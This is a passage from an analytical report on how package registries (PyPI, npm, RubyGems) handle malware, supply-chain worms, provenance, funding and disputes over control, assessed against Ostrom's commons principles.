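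An owner who objects to a quarantine has to persuade the administrators, who also impose quarantines. An administrator can lift a quarantine without loss to the project, but *Project Quarantine* describes no separate panel to hear an appeal. In Valencia's water court, by contrast, the syndic of the canal in dispute took no part in the decision. Only one of about 140 quarantined projects was restored, which may mean that administrators rarely make mistakes. It could also mean that some owners with a good case never pursued it.

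### The 2025 response times and the heavier load of 2026

PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 (PyPI, 2025). It dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24 hours, though a few complex cases took as long as four days. Assuming a total of 2,000, about 680 reports took longer than four hours and about 160, or roughly three a week, took longer than a day. Most malware on PyPI arrives in new, little-known packages, often with names that resemble popular ones, so a day's delay may do little harm. The same delay can do a great deal of harm when the malware is in a popular package. At the rate people downloaded the malicious LiteLLM releases, four hours would have meant about 188,000 downloads.

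These figures also leave out the time before anyone files a report. Hopper (2026), in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*, points out that response time matters only after detection. For LiteLLM, just over half of the exposure came before the first report. Toda and Mori (2026), in *CHASE*, mention a much worse case, a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud services. It had been on PyPI since March 2021 and had 37,100 downloads by the time researchers discovered it in November 2024. Removing it within minutes of a report would not have helped anyone who had already installed it.

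PyPI's workload grew in 2026. In *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, Larson (2026) counted more than 2,800 malware reports since the previous year's conference, a period that overlaps with the 2025 figures. He also reported more than 900 new projects a day, compared with an average of about 356 in 2025. In October, the PSF announced that the amount of malware published on PyPI and then removed had risen by 60% in a year, according to Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security Developer* (2026).

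PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes an installation program ignore releases younger than, say, three days, which allows time for malware to be found. Between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically, and a three-day cooldown would have protected all of them. Researchers who scan new uploads could still find malware even if everyone waited and there were no early victims to report it. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless users make an exception for them.

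### A few paid staff and the backlog of name disputes

Very few people do this work full-time. PyPI hired Fiedler in 2023 with support from Amazon's cloud division, and at the end of 2024 he was still its only full-time security employee. In an interview with Kennedy (2026), Fiedler said that paying for security work had produced good results, but that volunteers often step back once someone else is paid to do the work. This gives the volunteers a rest but puts more pressure on the staff. Seth Larson, who works on security for the wider Python ecosystem, told Kennedy that he tries to leave volunteers the tasks they might enjoy and takes on duller ones himself, such as watching for spam on the security team's mailing list. In October 2026, the PSF announced another security developer, Brett Smith, whose job includes removing malware from PyPI.

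Name disputes show how much one extra employee can achieve. A project's name on PyPI normally belongs to whoever registered it first. PEP 541 (a Python Enhancement Proposal, a public document that sets out a rule or design) covers disputed and abandoned names. Someone who wants to take over a project must show that its owner can't be reached, that it has had no release for a year and that the owner has been inactive on its home page. They must also have improved their own copy of the software and explain why they can't publish it under another name. The rule also lets administrators act against name squatting, which adamcysec describes in *PyPI's Terms of Use* as registering an empty package or one that does nothing.

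Transferring a project's name carries a security risk, because people who already use the old project may install the new owner's code as a routine update. Toda and Mori mention PEP 541 among the factors that complicate the threat from malicious packages. Administrators therefore have reason to be careful with transfer requests, but for a long time the main problem was that nobody had time to handle them.

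PyPI's review of 2025 put the former backlog at nine months. Maria, PyPI's first support specialist, wrote that the backlog was 16 months when the job began in July 2024, so the shorter figure may refer to a later date. In 2025, PyPI handled more than 500 name requests and 2,221 account recovery requests. It had cleared the backlog by December, and a new request now gets a first response in about a week.

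### Why administrators resist automatic blocking

A scanner can examine every upload before anyone reports it. PyPI began a scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it produced too many false alarms. For *Bad Snakes*, Duc-Ly Vu and colleagues asked PyPI's administrators what they would need from a scanner. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) reports that the administrators had about 20 minutes a week to review alerts, at roughly a minute each. They could tolerate a scanner that missed some malware, but not one that produced many false alarms. If the scanner blocked uploads automatically, each false alarm would block an honest publisher's release, and nearly all releases are harmless.

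Montaruli and colleagues built a detector for this small budget and tried it on 91,949 releases that appeared on PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025. They ran the trial themselves and reported the malware they found to PyPI. The detector scores each release, and its operator chooses the score that triggers an alert. The last column of the table uses the researchers' counts to estimate how long it would take to check every alert at a minute each.

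| Maximum false-alarm rate | Malicious releases caught, out of 216 | False alarms per day | Time to check all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 (36%) | 0.9 | 21 minutes a week |
| 0.1% | 92 (43%) | 2.2 | 33 minutes a week |
| 1% | 180 (83%) | 21 | 3 hours a week |
| 10% | 196 (91%) | 247 | 29 hours a week |
| 30% | 208 (96%) | 743 | 87 hours a week |

Montaruli and colleagues chose the 0.1% setting for PyPI. The detector caught about 2.5 malicious releases a day and raised about 2.2 false alarms. The researchers estimate that checking alerts would take 15 minutes a week, but this counts only the false alarms. An administrator can't know in advance which alerts are false and would have to check them all, which would take over 20 minutes. The extra time matters little if these checks save time on user reports later. A bigger weakness is that the detector missed 124 malicious releases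 over the whole trial, more than half of the known malware. The real share missed may be higher, because malware that nobody has noticed counts as harmless in the data.

Attackers can also adapt to a scanner. When the researchers disguised known malware, for example by encoding web addresses and rewriting commands, their best model's detection rate fell from 95% to 24%. Training the model on disguised examples raised the rate to 87%, but only against the same kinds of disguise.

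Scanners that use language models may offer a better trade-off. In CHASE, built by Toda and Mori, one AI agent plans the analysis and others decode hidden code and investigate suspicious web addresses. In a test on 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless packages, it caught 98.4% of the malware and wrongly flagged only two harmless packages. It took a median of 4.5 minutes per package. At that speed, scanning the roughly 2,500 daily releases in the 37-day trial would take about 190 hours of computing a day, or eight machines like Toda and Mori's. They used small open models from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But results on collections of known malware can be misleading. Montaruli and colleagues' detector found about 95% of the malware in such a collection and only 69% in an earlier set of live PyPI uploads.

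Anthropic has committed $1.5 million to the PSF over two years, and the planned work includes tools to automatically review every package uploaded to PyPI, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*. The PSF also wants to expand automatic quarantine. Automatic action is less risky than it would have been in 2020, when administrators could only delete a project, but a mistaken quarantine still interrupts everyone who relies on the project.

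A company can use much stricter checks than PyPI because it needs to check only the packages it uses. Montaruli and colleagues also tested their detector on 1,596 releases of packages used by a large software company. Even at the 10% setting, it raised only 46 false alarms in 37 days. No attack hit those packages during the trial, so the researchers couldn't measure how many attacks it would have caught.

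### Ten trillion downloads a year

Removing malware is only part of running a registry. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (May 2026), a joint statement by twelve organisations, describes the rest. Registries manage publishers' accounts and permissions, protect names, check and store uploads, and deliver files worldwide. They also secure their own systems, keep them online, provide search and statistics, write policies and help users. Most of this work depends on donated infrastructure, small paid teams and unpaid volunteers.

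The signatories, who include the PSF, expect public registries to serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, or over a billion an hour. The OpenJS Foundation and the Rust Foundation (2026) put the 2025 total at close to 10 trillion, so the forecast is best treated as a rough estimate. PyPI alone transferred 1.92 exabytes (1.92 billion gigabytes) in 2025 and averaged 81,000 requests a second. Bandwidth is a large cost for PyPI, though it may be a minor concern for a registry of small skills.

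PyPI depends on donors to cover the cost of running the registry. Fastly, which delivers internet content from servers around the world, provides much of the infrastructure. For about two weeks in August 2026, some PyPI downloads failed, partly because of a faulty configuration in Fastly's network and partly because of PyPI's own settings. One user's report helped PyPI trace the problem to a single Fastly server location.

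AI adds to the load because coding agents install packages as they work and make it easier for people to write and publish new ones. Attackers also use AI to produce malware faster and make it harder to detect. The joint statement cites the jump in new PyPI projects as evidence. The jump is consistent with this explanation, but the statement doesn't give agents' share of that growth or of the traffic.

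### Should companies pay?

The campaign for new funding began in September 2025 with an open letter signed by eight organisations, including the PSF. *Open infrastructure is not free* (Harris, 2025) reproduces the letter in full. The signatories argued that a few organisations bear most of the cost while the great majority of large users contribute nothing. Companies' automated systems often download the same files repeatedly when they could keep a copy. Some software vendors use public registries as a free delivery service for products that work only with a paid subscription.

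The signatories proposed that companies contribute in proportion to their use, or pay for faster and more reliable service at high volumes. Registries could also sell extras such as usage statistics. Ordinary and individual use would remain free. In the May 2026 statement, the signatories called more directly for commercial users to become "paying customers".

Charging would give companies a reason to stop wasting bandwidth and provide a steadier income than grants. The PSF's dependence on donors makes planning difficult. Alpha-Omega, an open-source security fund, supports Fiedler's and Larson's jobs, and Anthropic's money covers two years. Willison mentions that the PSF also withdrew an application for a US National Science Foundation grant in October 2025. The field evidence that Cox and colleagues collected on natural resources also supports charging, because proportional costs were much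 more common among the successful cases.

However, there are good reasons to keep access free. Most packages come from people who gave their work away so that others could use it, and a charge for downloads would raise money from that work without necessarily paying them. The charge would also be hard to collect, because anyone can download from PyPI without an account, so PyPI can't easily distinguish a company's server from a student's laptop. Requiring everyone to log in would burden the users who are supposed to keep free access. Companies might also delay security updates to save money, or expect a say over the rules in return for paying.

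Charging for guaranteed capacity, support and data avoids most of these problems, provided that basic downloads and malware protection stay free. But it would not by itself reduce the pressure on reviewers, which comes from uploads rather than downloads. To do that, the new income would have to pay for more reviewers or better tools. A fee for uploading might also reduce the pressure, but it would discourage volunteers and would not stop attackers who hijack established projects.

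In May 2026, registry operators formed the Sustaining Package Registries Working Group under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, to develop funding models and common policies, share information about threats and explain their costs to the public. In September, OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) announced that large technology companies were committing to sustainable funding, which Woollacott (2026) also reported in *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*. Each company still benefits from letting the others pay, so the pledges will matter only if the companies contribute regularly.

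### How PyPI measures up to Ostrom's principles

PyPI fails most clearly on proportional costs, because its heaviest users don't have to pay for what they use. It does better on monitoring. Users and researchers watch the packages, and the administrators work for or alongside a non-profit whose members elect its board. According to PyPI, the security firm Trail of Bits also completed an audit of the registry itself in 2026, funded by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. The audit found 14 problems, including one that let ordinary members of an organisation's account invite new owners. PyPI fixed 12 and accepted the other two without fixing them. It has also added a security tab that makes it easier for users to find evidence of where a release came from (Pogorelec, 2026, *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*).

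PyPI's sanctions are graduated, from a warning to deletion and the loss of an account, but they depend more on intent and danger than on the number of past offences. This suits a registry where, as on ClawHub, attackers can return under new accounts. PyPI's boundaries are also incomplete, because administrators often don't know who is behind a project. Conflict resolution is now reasonably quick for disputes over names, but it is weaker for quarantines because owners have no independent judge.

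PyPI largely meets the principle on the right to organise, because the PSF can set the registry's rules without a parent company's approval. It partly meets the principle on nesting, because companies and community projects can manage their own packages and teams through organisation accounts, and many users can add their own checks before installing packages.

A rule that PyPI introduced in July 2026 was only partly a collective choice. It stops publishers from adding files to a release more than 14 days old, so that an attacker with a stolen token can't add malware to a version that people have trusted for years. An earlier discussion had stalled because some projects added files to old releases to support new versions of Python. After the LiteLLM attack, PyPI checked how many projects would be affected and found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python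 3.14 more than 14 days after a release, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). Fiedler then took the idea to a packaging summit at the main US Python conference, where Hopper reports that he proposed a seven-day limit. Publishers could therefore influence the rule, but most of PyPI's million users did not attend the summit and had no vote on the rule.

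## npm: attacks through stolen publisher accounts

The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM on PyPI published under a name that people already trusted. Attackers had been doing the same on a larger scale since September 2025 on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that npm has more than 3.57 million packages. GitHub, a Microsoft company, owns npm, hosts many publishers' code and runs the automated builds that turn that code into packages.

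### A worm that travelled from publisher to publisher

On 14 September 2025, GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads copies of itself) that had entered npm through package maintainers' accounts. Installing an infected package also ran a script that searched the computer for passwords and access tokens. With a stolen npm token, the worm could publish infected versions of the victim's packages, which other people installed because they trusted the victim.

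Eight days later, GitHub announced that it had removed more than 500 compromised packages and was blocking uploads containing known traces of the worm (Decipher, *github aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns*, 2025). Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, so GitHub's figure probably refers to versions. In a separate incident that year, attackers used phishing e-mails to get malware into 18 packages run by a single maintainer. Together, these packages had more than 2.5 billion weekly downloads.

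GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* set out to limit publishing to three methods. Maintainers could publish from their own computers with two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Automated systems could use either tokens that expire after seven days or trusted publishing, which requires no stored token. GitHub had added trusted publishing to npm only that July and had meant to let publishers adopt it at their own pace.

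### The compromises of 2026

On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a library for sending web requests. Axios is downloaded over 100 million times a week, according to Rojas (2026) in *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8*. The LiteLLM attack on PyPI happened in the same month.

In May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). TanStack's maintainers all used 2FA and the project had already moved to trusted publishing, as GitHub was recommending, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. The attackers exploited weaknesses in the project's automated builds, which then published the malware, so they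 didn't need to steal a maintainer's account. Later that month another wave hit hundreds of packages, many connected with the AntV charting libraries. By early June, attackers had also put malware into 32 packages under Red Hat's official name, according to Mascellino's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (2026).

The largest attack of the year began on 4 August. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, counted 2,212 malicious versions of 444 packages in under four hours. An attacker took over one maintainer's GitHub account and released malware in 11 packages, including keyv, which has about 154 million weekly downloads. The worm then used credentials stolen from its victims to infect the other 433. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, put the affected packages'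 combined installs at two billion a month. Two days later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gave a different count of malicious versions, over 1,300.

The malicious keyv release appeared at 09:35 UTC, and someone raised the first public alarm at 10:17. By about 11:15, npm was again giving users the previous version. This took about an hour and 40 minutes, less time than PyPI's response to the LiteLLM attack. By 18:10 npm had restored safe versions of all 11 original packages, but at least two other packages still offered malware as their latest version.

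Smaller attacks continued through the autumn. In November, attackers used compromised maintainer accounts to release malicious versions of the bee-js library and a related desktop program, according to Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck* (2026).

### Punishing the account or stopping the release

Graduated sanctions depend on correctly identifying who broke the rule. On a Valencian canal, this was nearly always possible, because neighbours could see who had opened the gate. In the ChainDrop attack, the accounts that published the malware belonged to more than a dozen organisations whose credentials had been stolen. Banning those accounts would have punished the victims and left the attacker free to use the next set of stolen credentials. A milder penalty would not have helped either, because the owners had no misconduct to correct.

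The measures that helped were aimed at releases. npm withdrew the malicious versions, restored the last safe ones and, during Shai-Hulud, blocked new uploads that resembled the worm. It could do all of this without determining who was to blame. Withdrawing a single release also harms an innocent publisher much less than removing their account, so a registry can act on weaker evidence.

Accounts still matter because a registry has to lock thieves out. GitHub now makes high-impact npm accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of e-mail address or the use of a 2FA recovery code, since either may be the first sign of a takeover. The lock applies to every such account and doesn't imply that the publisher is at fault. A registry can also fairly require publishers to take precautions, as long as it doesn't assume that every victim of an attack neglected them, since TanStack was attacked despite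 taking precautions.

npm's scanner checks more than 30,000 packages a day, and hundreds of newly published ones contain malicious code, according to GitHub. A person confirms each detection before the company acts, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. However, releases can go live without passing a scan first. Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of the npm malware in their collection used no techniques to evade detection, which they attribute to the lack of a compulsory check before publication. Such a check would probably stop much of the crude malware at first, but it would also give attackers a reason to disguise their code.

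### What trusted publishing and provenance prove

To use trusted publishing, a project registers a code repository and one of its automated workflows with npm. When the workflow runs, the build service gives the workflow a short-lived, signed statement of its identity, and npm accepts the release if that identity matches the registration. The project can also attach a provenance attestation, a signed record of the repository, the workflow and the exact version of the source code that produced the package.

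These records are good evidence that a package came out of the project's usual process. Someone who has stolen only an npm token can often still publish, but the release will lack the records. According to Likhith, their absence was the clearest warning sign in the axios attack.

Provenance records don't show that an authorized person approved the code. In the ChainDrop attack, the intruder added malware to the repository under the maintainer's name and started the normal release process. The attestation for keyv was genuine and correctly named the compromised source code, so a tool that checked only for valid provenance would have accepted the release. The TanStack releases also had valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that a package in that campaign did too.

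Trusted publishing also depends on how carefully the registry checks that a package comes from the registered repository. In October 2026, researchers disclosed that npm compared the repository's name but not its permanent identification number. If a project had abandoned a repository, a stranger could claim the old name and publish as the project. Rojas reports that a scan found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million combined downloads. A trusted-publishing registration now expires unless the project uses it to publish successfully within 48 hours (Smith, 2026, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*).

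### Second factors and waiting periods

A 2FA check proves that whoever approved an action had the second factor at that moment, but not that they read the code. Attackers can also use a fake website to trick a maintainer into entering a one-time code, so GitHub plans to replace these codes with security keys that respond only to the genuine site.

Until 2026, npm's 2FA rules had a large gap. Automated systems can't tap a security key, so publishers could create tokens that skipped the check, and a thief who found one could skip it too. On 19 May, npm cancelled every such token that could publish or change packages, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. Publishers could still create new ones, but since the summer nobody has been able to use them to add a maintainer or create further tokens, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm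 bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). GitHub plans to stop these tokens from publishing packages directly, starting in January 2027.

Its preferred replacements are trusted publishing and staged publishing. In staged publishing, an automated system submits the new version, which stays private until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. This would probably have stopped the first ChainDrop releases, because the attacker had the maintainer's GitHub account and seems not to have needed his npm login. However, staged publishing is optional and protects users only if maintainers look at what they approve.

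GitHub has also tried to slow the spread of malware. Version 12 of the npm program, released on 8 July 2026, no longer runs a package's installation scripts unless the user allows them. Shai-Hulud had relied on these scripts. ChainDrop also relied on them four weeks after the release, which suggests that many computers were still using older versions. The new default does not block malware that runs only when someone uses the installed package.

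A waiting period, such as the cooldown that PyPI recommends, does not prove that a release is safe. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's packages, now waits three days by default, except for security fixes. Companies can also use GitHub's new package firewall to block brand-new versions (Zorz, 2026, *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*).

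InfoQ (2026) points out that many of GitHub's changes alter defaults rather than add options. Defaults protect people who never open the settings, and GitHub could change them quickly because it controls the registry, the installation program and much of the build system. The drawback is that publishers have little say. Some had asked for staged publishing for years, as GitHub acknowledges in *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025), but it arrived only in May 2026. That same month, some automated releases failed because their tokens had been cancelled, and maintainers had to replace the tokens.

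### A test on 1,997 packages

If releases published with a stolen token tend to lack evidence that earlier releases had, an installation program could refuse them. pnpm, an alternative to the standard npm program, has offered this as an optional policy since November 2025. It ranks a release from a trusted publisher above one with provenance alone, and provenance above no evidence. It refuses any version that ranks below the highest-ranked earlier release of the same package.

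*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested the policy on the latest versions of 1,000 of the most popular npm packages and 997 recently updated ones. pnpm blocked 16 installs of the popular packages (1.6%) and 76 of the recently updated ones (7.6%). In most cases, the release it refused was a dependency of the requested package.

One security fix caused 14 of the 16 popular failures. In June 2023, the maintainers of semver, a small package with about a billion weekly downloads, fixed a vulnerability in version 7 and published the fix with provenance. Many programs still used version 6, so in July a maintainer copied the fix to that version, or "backported" it, and published it by hand without provenance. pnpm treats the backport as a possible takeover, and nobody has published a newer version 6 to replace it. Of the 4,516 public projects that Santos-Grueiro found using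 the policy, 994 make an exception for this release.

The policy also misses most attacks. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases on npm and PyPI. The policy flagged 17 of the 41 releases, all in packages whose earlier releases carried evidence. With the access they had, the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the policy by adding evidence of their own, since pnpm checks whether provenance is present but not whether it comes from the right repository. Of the 1,654 attacked npm packages in a wider count, only 17.5% had earlier evidence to compare. This share is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 6.5% to 43.9%) because a few large campaigns account for many of the packages.

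Santos-Grueiro then tried to make the rule less disruptive. One variant compares a release only with earlier ones in the same release line, so a fix to version 6 doesn't have to match version 7. In two others, the project declares in advance how it will publish. The table shows how each variant affects the 92 failed installs and the 17 malicious releases that pnpm's own rule catches. The ranges depend on whether the registry had enforced the declaration from the start.

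| Rule | Popular installs that still fail | Recently updated installs that still fail | Malicious releases refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm's rule, which compares a release with all earlier ones | 16 | 76 | 17 of 17 |
| Compare only within the same line | at least 2 | at least 31 | 14 of 17 |
| The project must publish everything through its registered workflow | at least 16 | at least 70–75 | 17 of 17 |
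| The project may declare some lines as published by hand | at least 2 | at least 37–43 | 14–15 of 17 |

Every variant that lets in many more backports also lets in some attacks, because the two can look almost the same in the records that the rules compare. In the axios case, the maintainers had published version 0.30.3 by hand without provenance, and the attacker published 0.30.4 on the same line, from the same account and also without provenance. Only the recorded e-mail address distinguished the two releases, because the attacker had changed it, and the next attacker could leave it unchanged.

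If pnpm ignores releases more than a year old, all the popular installs work, because the backports that block them are older than that. However, a new backport still looks like an attack. Maintainers can resolve the ambiguity by publishing their fixes through the usual workflow. In April 2026, the maintainers of the uuid package copied one fix to three older lines, two through their trusted publisher and one by hand. pnpm blocked only the release published by hand, and it accepted the fix when the maintainers published it again through the workflow five days later. Using the workflow is more work for volunteers, and some old lines may have no working build process.

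Waiting did better than checking evidence. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The policy flagged all five that the one-day wait would have missed, so the two measures complement each other. The 12 incidents exclude attacks on a project's own build process, which the policy can't detect. But a one-day wait would also have protected users from the 11 packages that started ChainDrop.

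How much users can check about a release's origin depends on the registry. Santos-Grueiro compared npm and PyPI with Maven Central (for Java), crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby). In the main samples, 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages had at least one release with provenance. Maven Central requires a signature on every file, but its public records don't include the uploader's identity. On crates.io, 13% of packages had a record of trusted publishing. RubyGems had signatures for about 6% of releases, and the records examined didn't include the publisher's identity. Santos-Grueiro recommends that registries also publish how each uploader logged in. This would help users distinguish a fix the maintainer uploaded by hand from a release made with a stolen token, but not if the thief had taken over the whole account.

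### Skills copied from a repository

People often install a skill by copying its folder from a code repository, without a signed release. Provenance would add little here because its main use is to connect a finished package to its source, and a copied skill is already the source. Nothing shows that the owner approved the copied version, and npm's provenance doesn't show that either.

ChainDrop shows that copying code directly from a repository can expose developers to malware. The attacker added malware to the keyv repository about half an hour before the npm release. Some of the files were designed to run when a developer opened the project in a code editor or started an AI coding agent there, even if they never installed the package. npm could withdraw its own releases but had no control over copies people had taken from GitHub. A skill registry that only points to outside repositories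 would have the same problem.

The rule that registries should sanction the release carries over well to skill registries, provided that skills have distinct releases. A registry can create these by storing a fixed copy of each version and recording when it arrived. It can then block one version without banning the publisher, and users can stay on a version they have checked. This matters because a skill can change after people have come to trust it, as happened with some cloned skills on ClawHub.

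A waiting period also needs a reliable starting date, which the registry's own record would supply. Dates in a repository are unreliable because whoever makes a change can set its date. Waiting works on npm largely because security companies scan new releases and many developers quickly notice when a popular package misbehaves. But most ClawHub listings have no stars or comments, so a malicious skill could go three days without anyone looking at it. For skills, a delay is worth imposing mainly if someone has agreed to inspect the new version before the delay ends.

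## RubyGems: a dispute over who controls a registry

The people who maintained the software for RubyGems, the Ruby programming language's registry, disagreed with the non-profit that paid for its servers about who was in charge. In September 2025 the non-profit took control of the code, and six long-standing maintainers were no longer part of the project. Control of npm and PyPI is not in doubt, as GitHub runs npm and the Python Software Foundation runs PyPI.

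### Who did what before September 2025

Ruby programmers call a package a gem. RubyGems is the program that installs gems, Bundler works out which versions a project needs, and RubyGems.org is the public registry that serves both. Volunteers did most of the work on all three. Ruby Central, a non-profit that began in 2001 as a conference organiser, helped pay for the registry's hosting. In 2021 it merged with Ruby Together, which the Bundler maintainer André Arko had founded to raise money for maintenance, and became the only organisation paying people to run the registry. Brockmeier (2025) points out in *The RubyGems.org takeover* that the merger agreement did not give Ruby Central control of the RubyGems or Bundler code.

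In practice, the code and the service were hard to separate because they shared a GitHub organisation, an account that groups code repositories. It held both the public code and private settings for the registry's servers. Members of certain teams could deploy the registry or open its administration panel, which let them change a gem's owners, block users or reset their credentials. The organisation belonged to an enterprise account, whose owners could add or remove anybody. In the summer of 2025, it had five owners, all of whom worked on the software. Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, was not one of them, so he had to ask an owner whenever he wanted to withdraw someone's access to Ruby Central's registry.

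### From a resignation to a walkout

Arko resigned as a paid adviser to Ruby Central in June 2025 but kept a paid role as a backup on-call engineer. Ruby Central was short of money and wanted to cut that role, which cost $48,000 a year. In August, Arko offered to do it without pay in exchange for the registry's download logs. Members of Ruby Central's open-source committee objected that the logs contained personal data. Arko later said he wanted information about companies, not individuals.

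On 18 August the registry's security engineer, Samuel Giddins, gave notice. A week later Arko announced rv, a tool he and Giddins were building that could one day replace RubyGems and Bundler. Haught learned of it from the announcement and told the committee he had already been planning to speed up Arko's removal.

The dates below are in UTC and come mostly from GitHub's access logs. Richard Schneeman, who joined Ruby Central's open-source committee that October, analysed those logs in *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026).

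| September 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | At Haught's request, the maintainer Hiroshi Shibata removes Arko, Giddins and Martin Emde as enterprise owners and adds Haught. |
| 14 | Emde proposes written rules under which owners would vote on removals. Arko tells Ruby Central that he will find someone to restore his access, with or without its approval. |
| 16 | Shibata restores the three owners. Haught stays on as an owner. |
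| 17 | On a video call, four maintainers tell Haught that they reject a Ruby Central employee having control of the organisation. |
| 18 | Ruby Central's board votes to end Arko's and Giddins's access. Haught removes them, Emde and David Rodríguez, Bundler's most active contributor. |
| 18–19 | A board member takes Ellen Dash and 14 inactive developers off the GitHub teams. Shibata then removes Dash from the organisation, and Dash makes the dispute public. |
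| 23–24 | Josef Šimánek, who still has access, leaves in protest. Rodríguez turns down an invitation to return. |

In Dash's account, which Brockmeier summarises, every other maintainer lost access on the first day. The logs show a smaller change, in which three people lost their top-level control but could still administer the RubyGems and Bundler repositories, and Rodríguez gained access. Outsiders can't check this because GitHub shows people's roles only to members who can change the code.

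The removals on 18 September went further than Ruby Central intended. Haught did not know that removing people from the enterprise account would also remove them from every repository below it. He apologised by e-mail within an hour, but GitHub has no way to undo such a removal, so each person needed a new invitation. Ruby Central sent two invitations and cancelled Emde's after 14 minutes. Its first e-mails to Arko and Giddins that day did not mention that the two had lost access to the code, though Haught's apology to all four did.

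### The written rules and their gaps

The projects had written rules. Under Bundler's *Team changes*, an existing member nominates a newcomer, and the team must reach consensus before inviting them. Under RubyGems' *Pull Requests*, committers, who can change the code directly, may lose that right after more than 12 months of inactivity. They can ask for it back once the project accepts a new contribution from them.

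The 14 inactive developers fit the inactivity rule because none had contributed since 2022. Ruby Central had other reasons for removing Dash and the four people Haught removed. The team also did not reach consensus on adding Haught. Arko (2026) adds in *Four months of Ruby Central moving Ruby backward* that the old rules also required existing maintainers to approve removals, and that Ruby Central later proposed new rules with the same requirement.

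However, these rules covered joining the team and changing the code, and the enterprise account had no rules of its own. Shibata had created the account and promoted its first owners. Arko had made Emde an owner in 2023, for reasons Shibata did not know. In February 2025 Arko had removed Evan Phoenix, who held control on Ruby Central's behalf. Emde's proposal would have filled the gap, and Haught called it "a great start" on 18 September, the same day he removed Emde. Ruby Central also had no written procedure for departing staff. The team's rules were therefore broken in September, but there was little procedure governing the enterprise account, where the real power lay.

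### Ruby Central's reasons

Ruby Central was legally responsible for a service that stores personal data and delivers code to companies around the world. Two people with extensive access had left paid positions, and Ruby Central explained in its *Source of Truth Update* (2025) that employment or contractor agreements no longer covered them. Ruby Central also had no legal agreements with some of the people with access to its servers. An attacker who stole one of their accounts could have done great damage, and the Shai-Hulud worm was spreading through npm that week. When Arko announced on 14 September that he would get his access back regardless, Haught feared that an owner might remove him in return.

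Arko thought Ruby Central could have copied the code and run its own version. Ruby Central answered that a copy would not protect users as long as other people could publish the programs under their established names. This is a strong point because, although anyone can copy Bundler's code, people install it from the only gem called "bundler".

On 30 September Arko told Ruby Central that he could still access the registry's production systems, including the root account that controls its Amazon servers. Ruby Central had not changed the shared passwords. The episode supports Ruby Central's concern that former staff had too much access, but also shows that taking over the code had not fixed the problem. Ruby Central treated Arko's use of the account as a security incident, while Arko says he was reporting a flaw. Ruby Central found no evidence of harm to users' data or the service. In March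 2026 it said an independent audit was inconclusive because key logs no longer existed.

### The maintainers' reasons

The maintainers accepted that Ruby Central could decide who ran its servers, but they objected to its taking the code, which they had looked after for more than a decade, partly without pay. In a reply to a board member, reproduced in *Ruby Central Takes Over RubyGems* (mjtsai, 2025), Emde said that Ruby Central had sponsored people who worked on a library but had never been responsible for the library itself. Haught seems to have agreed. According to Arko, Haught wrote on 18 September that taking control of the whole codebase was "not proper or correct given the existing model".

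They also doubted that the removals made anyone safer. In August 2025 security researchers had described dozens of password-stealing gems, some more than two years old. Brockmeier observes that removing maintainers does nothing about malicious uploads like these. The removals may even have made matters worse, since Šimánek had helped take those gems down.

Ruby Central had good reason to end production access for people who had left, but much weaker reason to take the code, and it gave the repositories away a month later. Separating the private server settings from the public code first would have taken longer, but it would have addressed most of the security concerns without a fight over ownership.

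### Did a sponsor demand it?

Sidekiq, a Ruby software company, withdrew a $250,000 pledge because Ruby Central had invited David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the Ruby on Rails framework, to speak at its conference. Shopify, an e-commerce company whose board includes Hansson, had committed $1 million over four years. Ufuk Kayserilioglu, the Ruby Central board member who removed people from the GitHub teams on 18 September, worked for Shopify.

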